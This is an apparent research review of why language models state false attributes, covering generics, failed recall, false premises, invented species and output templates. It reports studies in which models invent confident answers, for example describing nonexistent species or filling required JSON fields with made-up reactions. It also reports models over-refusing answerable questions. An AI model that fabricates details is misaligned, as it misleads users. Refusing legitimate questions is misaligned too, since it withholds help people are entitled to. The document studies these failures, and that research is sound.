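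Generic statements, or generics, are difficult because their exceptions can far outnumber the cases that fit. *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?* (Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues, 2024) points out that people accept "mosquitoes carry malaria" although fewer than 1% of mosquitoes do. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that linguists have had trouble finding any systematic pattern in how generics tolerate exceptions.

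People do seem to follow a rough rule when they decide whether to accept a generic about a kind's features. Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, take it from earlier experiments by Ryu and colleagues:

$$A = -1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C - 0.01\,(P \times C)$$

$P$ is how common people think the property is within the kind, from 0 to 100. $C$ is how strongly the property distinguishes the kind from similar ones, and $A$ is how acceptable the generic is, both from −3 to 3. With these rounded coefficients, a property with a $P$ of 10 scores about 0.7 if it is distinctive ($C = 2$) and −2.5 if it isn't ($C = -1$). With a $P$ of 90, the scores are 2.3 and 1.5. People therefore accept generics about rare properties that are distinctive enough. Anyone who applies such a generic to the whole kind will be wrong about most of its members.

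Abassy and colleagues put the same questions to twelve models, including two reasoning models from 2026. The models weighed the two factors roughly as people do, though less clearly, and the most important factor was whether a model judged the statement factually true. Like people, most of the larger models rejected "Canadians are right-handed", even though most Canadians are right-handed. Models therefore seem to judge generic statements fairly sensibly, so any overgeneralisation probably comes from what models infer from those statements.

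Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues tested whether models treat generics as universal statements. They put "all", "most" or "some" in front of generics that people had written online, and checked which word made the property easiest for a model to predict. For "tigers have stripes", they would compare the probability of "stripes" after "all tigers have", "most tigers have" and "some tigers have". Across three Mistral models, "all" and "most" each made the property easiest to predict for about 40% of the generics, and "some" did for about 18%.

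Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues suspect that the high share for "all" reflects overgeneralisation, which people also show when they agree that all ducks lay eggs. But "all" is the right word for many generics, such as "omnivores eat both plants and animals". The researchers hadn't labelled which generics have exceptions, so they couldn't tell how often "all" was a mistake.

Mentioning an exception can also make models less likely to accept a generalization they had agreed with. In *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?*, Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2024) started with generics that seven open models had accepted, such as "birds fly". When they stated an exception ("penguins don't fly") and asked again, agreement fell significantly for every model. Leidinger and colleagues describe this as human-like, but they also say that people go on believing that birds fly, so the models'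 behavior seems more like the opposite.

Agreement also fell after a supporting example, such as "owls fly", and after an irrelevant one, such as a sentence about hoes. With irrelevant examples, agreement dropped below 50% for four of the seven models on everyday generics. Perhaps models are more likely to answer "no" the second time they are asked a question, whatever comes in between. The Leidinger results are better evidence that these models gave unstable answers than that they overgeneralised.

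Misra and colleagues tested exceptions more directly with COMPS, which compares the probability a model gives to a property such as "can fly" after "a robin" with its probability after "a penguin". They ran its 49,280 pairs on 22 models, all from 2022 or earlier. The models did well when the two things were very different, such as a lion and tea for "is a mammal". When the two were similar, accuracy fell by as much as 25 percentage points (chance is 50%).

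The researchers then introduced made-up animals, as in "A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly." The models appeared to manage this inference, but their performance dropped sharply when the researchers added a sentence saying that a "dax" is a penguin. Some of the larger models fell below chance when that sentence came just before the conclusion, apparently because they gave the property to whichever animal the text had mentioned last. BERT may have described a bird as four-legged for an equally crude reason.

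Similarity also affects which attributes a model passes from one thing to another. Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, asked four small open models questions such as "Given that dogs are daxable, is it true that corgis are daxable?" Because "daxable" is a made-up word, the models had no stored facts about it. The right answer was yes for members of the category and no for other things, and the models gave it in 79% to 90% of cases.

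The probability of "yes" also rose with similarity, with a correlation between 0.59 and 0.68 for a measure of similarity based on human judgments. By that measure, a bee (0.92) is more like a bird than a penguin is (0.82). Category membership mattered too, since most of the models still answered "no" more often than "yes" for similar things outside the category.

Rodriguez and colleagues then located the part of each network's activity that carried the inference. Copying that activity from one question into another changed the answer as predicted in 80% to 85% of ordinary cases, but in only 63% to 67% of cases where category and similarity pointed to opposite answers. The models don't seem to represent category membership separately from similarity.

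People show the effect too. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, the psychologist Sloman found in 1998 that people extend a new property from birds to robins more readily than to penguins. A model with this tendency should be less likely to say that penguins fly, but also less likely to say, correctly, that they have feathers. It might also give penguins attributes of animals they resemble. Birds don't have fur, so a model that produced the fur in the invented penguin description might have taken it from seals. This is a guess, but it fits the pattern expected from overgeneralisation, in which models wrongly give unusual members of a category attributes that are true of the category or of a lookalike.

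### Stored facts that a model fails to recall

A model that has stored a fact may still not give it when asked. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate missing knowledge (the empty shelves) from failed recall (the lost keys). They tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

To check whether a model had stored a fact, researchers gave it the original passage, typically about 100 words, cut off just before the answer. In one task the model continued the passage, and in another it answered a question about the missing fact. The model had eight attempts at each task. The researchers counted the fact as encoded if more than half of the gradable attempts on either task were right.

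A fact counted as known only if the model passed a harder test without seeing the passage. The model had to answer each of four questions correctly in more than half of its attempts, again with eight attempts per question. Two of the questions followed the order of the original text, and two reversed it. For example, if the text mentions the band Oasis and then the club where it first played, the reversed question is which band played its first show at that club.

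Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26% to 34% directly. When the models reasoned before answering ("thinking"), failures fell to 11–12%. In models designed for it, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and at most about 20% of those they hadn't encoded. None of the questions required a chain of deductions, so Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps a model recall facts it has already stored.

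Rare facts were harder to recall even when a model had encoded them. For Gemini 3 Pro, the results for the most and least visited fifths of the Wikipedia pages were:

| | Most visited pages | Least visited pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Encoded facts recalled directly | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Gain in recall from thinking, in percentage points | 11.3 | 20.1 |

Reversed questions were also harder. GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9% of encoded facts in the original order and 74% in reverse. But when the questions were multiple choice, the reversed ones were no harder for any model and easier for most, so the models could recognize answers that they failed to produce. Small models more often lacked the facts altogether. Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters had not encoded and could not work out 85% of them, compared with 23% for the version with 27 billion.

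The rates for leading models probably don't apply to everyday attributes. Calderon and colleagues deliberately chose facts that a model could not guess, and they caution that their findings may not hold outside Wikipedia. Anyone who knows that penguins are birds can guess that they have feathers. This fact is also far better known than most of the facts in the test, and models recalled well-known facts more easily. The test was also strict, because failing one of four questions about a fact counted as failing the fact. Half of those questions ran in reverse, from the attribute to the thing, whereas a description goes from the thing to its attributes, and "What has feathers?" has no single answer.

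The same mechanism may cause errors in descriptions of everyday objects and animals, even if the rates differ. A model that describes a penguin as furry but picks "feathers" when offered a choice has failed to recall something it had stored, much as in the semantic illusions that Kim and colleagues describe. The colour experiments also fit this explanation, since five examples about other objects were enough to elicit many correct colours.

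Rewording a question may not be enough to get a model to state a fact it left out. Calderon and colleagues asked each question in two phrasings, one close to the Wikipedia text and one more natural, and found no significant difference for any model. However, they compared overall score distributions, so a model might still state a particular fact under one phrasing and not the other.

### Telling the causes apart

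The causes predict different mistakes, and an experimenter could look for different evidence of each.

| Cause | Typical error | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Rare facts and guessing | A precise but wrong detail, such as an aircraft's range | Wrong answers vary between attempts, and errors fall as mentions in the training text rise |
| Reporting bias | A real but unusual attribute, such as green for bananas | Answers follow counts in text more closely than people's judgments |
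| Overgeneralisation | An attribute of the category or of a lookalike, such as flight for penguins | Exceptions cause more errors than typical members, and the model passes on made-up attributes in the same way |
| Failed recall | Any false attribute | The model gives the right answer after thinking, or picks it from a list |

Failed recall explains why the right attribute is missing, while reporting bias and overgeneralisation help explain which wrong one takes its place, so these explanations can apply to the same mistake. For example, if a model fails to recall that penguins can't fly, it may fall back on what is true of most birds. Evidence that it had stored the right answer wouldn't show where the wrong one came from.

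If a model sometimes says that penguins have fur, the first check is whether the error disappears when the program always picks the most probable token. If it does, random sampling produced the error, and the model already gave the right answer a higher probability. If the error persists, asking the model to choose between "fur" and "feathers" would show whether it can recognise the right answer. Counting how often a large collection of text describes penguins as furry or feathered would test for reporting bias. To test for overgeneralisation, the experimenter could use a made-up property, asking the model whether penguins are daxable given that seals are, and then repeat the question with robins in place of seals. If "yes" is about as probable for seals as for robins, the model may well be borrowing attributes from animals that look similar.

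Reporting bias seems the least likely of these causes in the strongest models of late 2026, at least for colours, because GPT-3 and PaLM had overcome much of it by 2022 when given examples in the prompt. The evidence that models pass attributes on too freely comes mostly from small or old models. Failed recall has the most direct support from recent large models, and it can affect well-known facts as well as obscure ones. It probably best explains the few remaining errors about familiar things, although the main study deliberately excluded obvious facts.

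## Can the wording of a request cause false attributes?

A request can itself contain a false attribute. Asking "How many eyes does the sun have?" assumes that the sun has eyes, and GPT-3 answered that it has one. An untrue assumption like this is called a false premise. Early models often accepted false premises that they rejected when asked about them directly. The strongest current models probably do this rarely with familiar things, but at least one widely used small model still does it often, and much larger models have accepted false premises about specialist subjects and invented species.

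### Eggs that tigers don't lay

*Won't Get Fooled Again* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) represents each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. The question "How many eyes does the sun have?" has an answer only if the triple (sun, has, eyes) is true. Rewording it as "Does the sun have eyes?" removes this false premise, because the answer can be no.

They asked five models whether tigers' eggs are bigger than chickens' eggs, and separately whether tigers lay eggs.

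| Model | Are tigers' eggs bigger? | Do tigers lay eggs? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Yes | No |
| OPT | Yes | No, they are mammals |
| Jurassic-1 | No, the same size | They bear live young |
| Bloom | No, smaller | No |
| Macaw | Yes | Yes |

When asked directly, four of the five models said that tigers don't lay eggs, but they still compared the eggs when a question assumed that tigers do. Macaw accepted the premise both times, although Hu and colleagues write that every model answered the direct questions correctly. Another question treated *Faustus* and *Hamlet* as Chinese classics, and all five models rejected that premise when asked directly. These are only examples, so they don't show how often a model accepted a premise that it rejected when asked directly.

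For the FalseQA dataset, 20 people wrote 2,365 questions with obviously false premises. Of these, 23% assume that a thing has a property it lacks, 20% that it does something it can't do, and 11% that something impossible exists, such as human wings. More than half of the questions thus contain something close to a false attribute. Most of the others concern events, logic or facts from the wrong setting, such as when Zuckerberg started Google. The writers also changed a few words in each question to make its premise true, so that a model couldn't spot the false premises by style alone.

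Before training on these questions, Macaw challenged only 8.7% of the false premises. Hu and colleagues then trained it on some of the pairs and tested it on others. They also checked whether it had begun to reject ordinary science questions.

| Training | False premises caught | Ordinary questions wrongly rejected | Match with reference answers on ordinary questions (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7% | 0% | 55.0 |
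| 256 pairs | 81.3% | 23.9% | 23.9 |
| 256 pairs, plus ordinary questions | 72.1% | 1.8% | 30.4 |
| All 1,187 pairs | 88.8% | 12.6% | 32.3 |
| All 1,187 pairs, plus ordinary questions | 85.6% | 1.4% | 49.1 |

Training on 256 pairs can't have given Macaw the facts behind hundreds of unrelated test questions. It must mostly have changed how the model used facts it had already stored, so this is another case of failed recall. Hu and colleagues suggest that the models' training data contained few such questions, because people rarely write them. But they concede that it is hard to establish what knowledge a model has stored, and some of the remaining failures may reflect missing knowledge.

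The training also made the model reject some valid questions that resembled trick questions. Even the last version in the table rejected about 12% of the FalseQA questions whose premises the writers had corrected, judging by its overall accuracy of 86.7%.

The same trade-off appeared when Hu and colleagues put solved examples in the prompt instead of training the model. With no examples, one version of GPT-3 labelled 98.5% of the false-premise questions as tricky, but its overall accuracy was only 53.2%. Half of the questions were sound, so it must have labelled about 92% of those as tricky. With two solved pairs in the prompt, it labelled 88% of the false-premise questions and about 38% of the sound ones as tricky. Using four pairs improved the results only slightly. A prompt that warns a model about false assumptions should therefore also be tested on true ones, such as that penguins have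 feathers, because the warning might make the model reject them.

### Do newer models still accept obvious falsehoods?

Hu and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT, then new, already handled such questions well. In *MultiHoax*, Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025) write that recent models handle FalseQA's simple questions easily. They give no scores for this claim, which they make to explain why they wrote harder questions. One of their questions asks which Iranian wrestler won gold in a certain weight class at the first Olympics where Zahra Nemati carried the flag. A model has to work out which Olympics that was before it can find that no Iranian won that class. All six models they tested struggled with such questions.

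*Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) includes FalseQA's 687 test pairs but doesn't treat them as a clean benchmark. One question, about how to light a fire and put it out at the same time, appeared in both the false-premise and the answerable halves.

*RuozhiBench*'s results (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2025) seem to contradict the remark in *MultiHoax*. The benchmark contains 677 trick questions, such as "If you stretch your leg to trip a moving car, will it overturn?", collected from a Chinese internet forum devoted to them. Three judge models rated each answer from 0 to 4. Claude 3 Haiku scored highest of the models tested, at 62%, and GPT-4o scored 54%. People scored more than 90%.

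These scores are weak evidence about current models or about descriptions of animals. All the models tested date from 2024 or earlier. The forum's users wrote the questions to be deceptive, and many ask what would happen in an absurd situation rather than what a thing is like. The judges also disagreed widely, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet rating answers about two points lower on average than Llama 3.3 70B did on the same five-step scale. When Zhai and colleagues had models choose between a better and a worse answer instead, Llama 3.1 70B came first with 78% (chance is 50%), and Claude 3 Haiku fell to the middle of the ranking. The models did get higher ratings on ordinary versions of the same questions, so the traps caused at least part of the difficulty.

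Among tests of more recent models, the closest to the tiger comparison is in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic asks a model directly whether a made-up concept is real, then asks a second question that presumes it is. The model fails if it rejects the concept in its first answer but goes along with it in its second. Opus 4.5 failed less often than the other models compared, and Anthropic describes the test as nearly saturated.

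Anthropic later made the test harder. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of a 2026 system card, Claude Mythos Preview scored 80.0% on the harder version, Opus 4.6 scored 76.0% and the smaller Haiku 4.5 scored 56.7%. The failure rates don't measure how often models give false attributes, because the premises are obscure inventions and, under the rule in the Opus 4.5 card, a model that believed in the concept both times would pass.

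Knowledge of the subject seems to matter a great deal, because a model can't correct a false premise unless it knows enough to recognise the error. In *Quantum-Audit* (2026), Opus 4.5 correctly handled only 65.7% of 350 false-premise questions about quantum computing, and GPT-5.2 Pro 64.9%. Both models scored about 80% on open-ended questions without false premises. One false-premise question assumed that a well-known quantum algorithm solves a much wider class of problems than it does. By contrast, nearly all models know enough about tigers to recognise a false premise about them.

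Models still get some obvious questions wrong. In *Humanity's First Exam*, 8% of the wrong answers came from false premises or altered puzzles. Even so, the leading models of late 2026 would probably reject almost all of the false premises about animals and objects in FalseQA.

More reasoning may not always help. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions that a model should not answer outright, including some with false premises. Training models to reason made them hold back 24% less often on average. Reasoning can help a model recall that tigers are mammals, but training it to reach an answer may also make it less likely to reject the question.

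The strength of the wording matters too. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) cites a 2024 study of health questions in which models agreed with false claims more often when the question presupposed them more strongly.

### Apple's on-device model

Pandey, Pandey and Raghu reported in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (August 2026) that a widely used small model still accepted most false premises. The model they tested, which Apple lets developers build into apps, has about 3 billion parameters and runs on the user's device.

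The test had 110 unanswerable questions, each with a false premise. The paper's example is a question about a property of something that doesn't exist. Apple's model gave a confident invented answer to 69.1% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 26.4% for Gemma 3 4B, 12.7% for Llama 3.2 3B and 7.3% for Ministral 3B, three models of similar size. Apple's model declined or challenged the other 30.9% but refused only one of 150 answerable questions, so it could tell the two kinds apart to some extent.

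The grading may have exaggerated the gap. A program searched each answer for phrases that declined the question or challenged its premise, so it could miss a correction that was worded unusually. An invented answer counted only if the model rated its own confidence at 80 or more out of 100. Apple's model nearly always rated its confidence close to 99 on factual questions, while another model's invented answer could go uncounted if its rating was below 80.

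The models also ran under different conditions: Apple's had to fit its answers into a fixed structure, while the others ran on a hosted service. A required answer field might encourage a model to fill it, just as a template with a slot for wing colour might lead a model to give a colour for an animal without wings. The cause of the 43-percentage-point gap between Apple's model and the next-worst is uncertain, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

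Pandey and colleagues reduced the errors by asking each question five times and withholding the answer when the responses disagreed. On a subset of 76 false-premise questions, confident inventions fell from 57 to 2. The method works because a model with no fact to recall tends to invent something different each time. But it also withheld 72% of the answers to ordinary factual questions. Of the answers that remained, 83% were right, compared with 43% when the model answered every question.

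### Animals and plants that don't exist

A request to describe a species implies that the species exists. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested models on such requests using invented scientific names. They mixed words from real names in a large taxonomic database and checked that the results weren't in it. They invented 2,000 animal names and 2,000 plant names, as well as names of bacteria and medicines. The prompts were ordinary requests for information, such as "I want to know more about animal Penapis lusitanica."

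A correct answer said that the model didn't know the species or that the species might not exist. A judge model marked whether each answer treated the species as real, and it agreed with people on about 95% of a sample. The last column of the table, from a separate test by Bang and colleagues, shows the share of answerable questions about Wikipedia articles that each model declined to answer.

| Model | Described invented animals | Described invented plants | Declined answerable questions |
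|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 29% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11% | 14% | 57% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 19% | 71% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42% | 45% | 52% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 45% | 90% | 14% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 59% | 93% | 64% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 62% | 76% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 74% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 82% | 4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70% | 77% | 23% |
| Mistral Nemo | 74% | 96% | 1% |
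| Gemma 2 27B | 78% | 76% | 19% |
| Mistral 7B | 93% | 99% | 8% |

The two Llama models at the top look good partly because they declined many questions of every kind. Llama 3.1 8B described few invented animals, but it also declined 83% of questions that had answers. GPT-4o declined few answerable questions but described many invented animals. Models that declined many answerable questions did not always decline to describe invented species. Claude 3 Haiku declined 64% of the answerable questions and still described 93% of the invented plants.

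Some of these answers gave few details. One Claude model wrote that an invented plant belonged to the genus in its name, flowered and was native to Mexico, then added that it could not confidently say more. Anyone who knows how scientific names work could make similar guesses. *Penapis* is a real genus of bees and *lusitanica* means "from Portugal", so "a Portuguese bee" is a sensible reading of the name, although no such species is known. The percentages measure how often a model treated the species as real, not how many false attributes it gave.

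For a real but obscure species, the same guesswork would often produce true claims. A model with information only about the genus can correctly describe a little-known bee as having six legs and wings. It is more likely to be wrong about what distinguishes the species from its relatives, such as its size, colouring, range or food. A fluent description is therefore poor evidence that the model has any information specific to that species.

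Bang and colleagues' results on Wikipedia questions support this concern. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet gave wrong answers more often on the most obscure topics. Llama 3.1 405B declined more of the obscure questions, and its error rate on the questions it answered stayed roughly constant. These models are all old now, but newer ones don't always guess less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model declined fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 when it couldn't look anything up, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

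Someone who wants descriptions of obscure species could include some invented names in the request. If the model describes most of the invented species, its descriptions of the real ones need checking against a reference work. If it describes only the real species, that is a good sign, though it doesn't show that every attribute is right.

### Rewriting a leading request

Suppose someone asks a model to "describe the penguin's soft fur and explain how it keeps the bird warm". The request presupposes that penguins have soft fur. A neutral version would be "describe what covers a penguin's body and explain how it keeps the bird warm", which lets the model answer "feathers" without contradicting the user.

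One way to find a presupposition is to deny the sentence and see what remains. "The penguin's fur is soft" and "the penguin's fur is not soft" both imply that the penguin has fur. Different requests about the same attribute presuppose different amounts:

| Request | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|
| Why is a penguin's fur so soft? | Penguins have fur, and it is soft |
| Describe a penguin's fur | Penguins have fur |
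| What covers a penguin's body? | Something covers it |
| Do penguins have fur? | Nothing about what covers them |

The last request presupposes the least, but it still mentions fur, and some older models answered yes to far too many questions of this form. The question about what covers the body names no candidate, so the model has to supply the attribute itself. Someone who wrongly believes that penguins have fur can also write this question more easily, because they only have to name the kind of attribute they want to know about.

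## Does asking for attributes in a fixed structure reduce errors?

There seems to be no published controlled test in which one model describes the same everyday things both freely and in a fixed structure, and people check the claims for accuracy. Evidence from related tasks suggests that worked examples can help a model give attributes it has stored, but that required fields can lead it to invent some. A strict format can also lower accuracy on reasoning tasks, mostly in small and open models.

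### Three kinds of structure

A prompt can set the structure of a description with worked examples, a list of attribute types, or a separate question for each attribute.

| Structure | Prompt for a snail |
|---|---|
| Worked examples | Properties of a duck: it has feathers, it has webbed feet, it swims. Properties of a snail: |
| List of attribute types | Describe a snail. Give its colour, legs, covering, sound and diet. |
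| Separate questions | What covers a snail's body? (Then, in a new conversation: What does a snail eat?) |

Worked examples show the model what kind of attribute to give and how briefly to state it. They can also help it recall facts. Examples about other objects helped PaLM name the right colours, and two solved examples improved GPT-4o's judgments in the NOVA study. However, the model may copy attributes from the examples. If every example mentions legs, it may be more likely to say that a snail has legs.

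A list of attribute types should mainly make descriptions more complete, because it includes obvious attributes that a free description might leave out. It may also keep the model away from details such as exact measurements, which caused most of GPT-4's errors about aircraft. But a heading such as "Sound" can wrongly imply that the object or animal makes a sound.

Asking about each attribute in a new conversation stops one error from leading to another, because the model can't see its earlier answers. For the same reason, its answers can contradict each other. This method also costs more, since 12 questions about each of 1,000 things means 12,000 requests. These effects are plausible, but no one seems to have measured them on descriptions.

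### Three examples, thirty runs

Hansen and Hebart (2022), in *Semantic features of object concepts generated with GPT-3*, used worked examples to produce feature norms for 1,854 objects. They asked GPT-3 a question such as "What are the properties of a chair?" and replaced its answer with the properties that people had listed in the McRae norms. After three of these exchanges, they asked about a new object. Adding more examples didn't seem to improve the answers.

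The researchers ran the procedure 30 times with different examples, much as a psychologist would ask 30 people. A program then split compound attributes, merged synonyms and discarded attributes that rarely came up for an object.

| | McRae norms | CSLB norms | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 541 | 638 | 1,854 |
| Attributes per concept | 13.4 | 35.5 | 67.4 |
| Correlation with people's similarity ratings (317 shared concepts) | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

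For the last row, Hansen and Hebart used objects' attributes to calculate how similar pairs of objects were, then compared the results with people's similarity ratings. GPT-3's attributes predicted the ratings about as well as the CSLB norms did.

This doesn't show that the attributes were true. If GPT-3 had listed four legs for every bird, a robin and a sparrow would still have looked alike. Hansen and Hebart saw "no obvious errors" in the most frequent attributes of several objects, but they didn't score the full set for truth. They also didn't report results for prompts without examples, so we can't tell whether the examples made GPT-3 more accurate. They warn that its answers may have mimicked the human answers in the prompt instead of reflecting the model's own knowledge.

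Pooling the runs may do more for accuracy than the examples do. Suppose a false attribute has a 3% chance of appearing in each run. If the program keeps only attributes that appear in at least four of the 30 runs, it has about a 1% chance of keeping this one. It will almost certainly keep an error that appears in half the runs, and it will usually drop a true attribute that the model rarely mentions.

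### Choosing the attribute types first

Researchers who classify images have tried several structures. Many use CLIP to score how well a photograph matches a text about each category, then pick the category that matches best.

Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3 for features useful for distinguishing a category, such as a lemur, in a photo. They ended the prompt with the start of an answer and a hyphen, which usually produced a bulleted list. One or two worked examples made the format more reliable. Their method, which later researchers call DCLIP, attaches each feature to the category's name, as in "tiger, which has stripes". It scores each category by averaging how well these texts match the photo, so a longer list of features gives a category no advantage.

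The list format didn't prevent mistakes about what a word meant. GPT-3 described a Vespa, the Italian scooter, as a wasp, because *vespa* is Italian for "wasp". Changing the name to "Vespa scooter" fixed this.

*What does a platypus look like?* (Pratt, Covert and colleagues, 2022) used a looser method called CuPL. They asked GPT-3 several ordinary questions, like the one in the title, and sampled ten one-sentence answers to each. For ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories, they used five questions and got 50 sentences per category. They added the type of thing when a name was ambiguous, such as "boxer", which can mean a dog or an athlete.

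Ding, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Tree of Attributes Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models*, imposed more structure. They used GPT-3.5 in three steps:

1. **Choose attribute types.** They told the model about the image collection and asked which attributes were relevant to it, such as shape, colour or texture.
2. **Write an example.** The model described one randomly chosen category under those headings.
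3. **Describe every category.** The model followed the example as a template for all the others.

A heading can hold several descriptions. For dumplings, the shapes included "round with a pleated edge" and "crescent-shaped", which don't contradict each other because dumplings come in both shapes. A mistake in the example could spread, because the prompt for every other category includes that example. Ding and colleagues also found that the model sometimes gave identical descriptions to similar categories. These descriptions may be true, but they leave out what distinguishes one category from another.

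Qu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *MADS*, started from encyclopedia articles instead of the model's memory. A model sorted each article's sentences under headings such as size and shape, and dropped those that didn't fit. Where an article had little under a heading, the model added details itself, such as an animal's fur and texture in one case where the article didn't describe them. Qu and colleagues tested whether the finished texts helped to classify images, but they didn't test whether the added details were true.

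### Why image accuracy doesn't measure truth

Results from image classification are mixed on whether structure helps. Using the same version of CLIP, Pratt and colleagues report an ImageNet accuracy of 76.7% for CuPL's free sentences and 75.0% for DCLIP's lists, and they suspect that the strict format lowered DCLIP's score. Ding and colleagues found that structured descriptions scored 81.0 and unstructured ones 78.9, on a measure that covers both categories used in training and new ones.

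Neither comparison isolates the effect of structure. CuPL also used more questions, and Ding and colleagues changed both how they organized the descriptions and how the image model used them.

A more basic problem is that false descriptions can work as well as true ones. In *Waffling around for Performance*, Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) introduced WaffleCLIP, a method that replaces GPT-3's features with random words and characters, so that a waffle might have "foot loud" instead of a round shape.

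| Text added to the category's name | Average accuracy on eight image sets |
|---|---|
| None | 57.34% |
| GPT-3's features for that category | 58.56% |
| Random words and characters | 58.57% |
| Random features from GPT-3's lists, the same for every category | 58.16% |

Many of the features in the last row must have been false of most categories, yet accuracy was only 0.4 points lower than with the right features. This is probably because every text still contained the category's name, and averaging over several versions of a text gives a steadier match. A photograph of a penguin will match "penguin, which has fur" far better than "toaster, which has two slots". With two other versions of CLIP, accuracy was 0.2 and 0.6 points higher with the real features than with random text, so the features' content may matter a little.

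*Interpreting and Analysing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge* (Sammani and Deligiannis, 2024) compared four prompts for listing features. One asked for useful visual features, and another asked what makes a category different from others of the same type. When GPT-4o mini wrote the features, accuracy on ImageNet ranged only from 68.35% to 68.56% across the four prompts. With the first prompt, accuracy was 68.19% for Llama 3.1 8B and 68.42% for the much stronger GPT-4o. Accuracy barely differs between these two models, so it is unlikely to reveal a modest change in the number of false attributes.

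Saha and colleagues did check such lists for truth, but they didn't compare free and structured versions.

### A template for a snail

Suppose someone describes a garden snail using a template with slots for colour, legs, covering, sound and diet. The answers here are invented.

| Slot | Every slot needs a positive answer | "None" and "does not apply" allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | Brown | Brown |
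| Legs | One | None |
| Covering | A hard shell | A hard shell |
| Sound | A soft chirp | None |
| Diet | Leaves | Leaves |

When the template requires an answer in every slot, two of the five claims are false. A snail has one muscular foot, which might be why the model listed a leg, and it has no voice. When the template allows "none", all five answers are true.

The template should allow four answers for slots without a specific value: "none", "does not apply", "varies" and "not known". "None" means that the thing lacks the part or ability, as a snail lacks legs. "Does not apply" suits a slot that makes no sense for the thing, such as the colour of a snail's legs. "Varies" suits the colour of a car, and "not known" suits a fact that the model can't recall. "None" is a claim, so a checker should mark it false if it appears under legs for a duck. An evaluator should also count "not known"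 answers, because using them too often would lower coverage without lowering precision.

Slots with a fixed set of options are riskier than slots for free text. If the only options for covering are fur, feathers and scales, a snail has no right answer. Some software enforces the options with grammar-constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the format. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, write the resulting probability of a token $x_t$ as

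$$p_{\text{GCD}}(x_t) \propto p(x_t) \cdot \mathbf{1}[x_t \text{ is allowed}]$$

where $p$ is the model's ordinary probability, given the text so far. Suppose the model gives "shell" a probability of 0.94, "scales" 0.03, "fur" 0.02 and "feathers" 0.01. Blocking "shell" leaves a total of 0.06, so the probabilities become 50% for scales, 33% for fur and 17% for feathers. A model that was nearly certain of the right answer is now sure to give a wrong one.

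### Tests of compulsory fields

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) directly tested compulsory fields, though not on descriptions of objects or animals. Usman showed 13 models a social media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but not the text of the replies, and asked how people were reacting. Any description of the reaction therefore had to be invented. The models answered in free text or in JSON, a format of named fields that programs can read. One JSON version allowed "insufficient evidence" or an empty value in each field, and the other required an answer.

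| Model | Free text | JSON with a way out | JSON with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Phi-4 14B | 92% | 98% | 100% |

The percentages show how often the models invented details. Opus and Haiku had low rates with required fields mainly because they refused to fill in the form, which is honest but would break a program that expected JSON. All nine open models invented reactions every time the fields were required, and at least 60% of the time when they had the option not to give one. Five of them never used that option in the fields that mattered, even when the software enforced a format that allowed it.

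The type of field made a large difference. In a second test, GPT-5.5 received a customer's support ticket for a phone call that nobody had transcribed. In all 20 trials, it invented the customer's mood, which it had to choose from a fixed list. It never invented a quotation, because that field took free text and it could write that none was available.

In an earlier version of the task, telling models not to infer people's feelings cut inventions in free text from 39% to 4%, but with required fields, the instruction made no difference for four of the six models tested.

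These models lacked evidence, whereas most models can presumably state correctly that snails have no legs. But GPT-5.5 gave the honest answer in free text, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the answers it invented when given fixed options. The difference between fixed options and free text therefore seems likely to apply to attributes too. Anyone using a template could first test it on a few things that lack the attribute, such as a snail for legs or a penguin for flight, and check whether the model answers "none".

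### Does a strict format lower accuracy?

A format can also cause errors when every field has a right answer. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, gave five models the same problems with different output formats. On school mathematics, GPT-3.5 was right 76% of the time in ordinary text, 75% when the prompt only asked for JSON, and 49% when the prompt also specified the fields. Almost all of its JSON was readable, so broken formatting didn't cause the drop.

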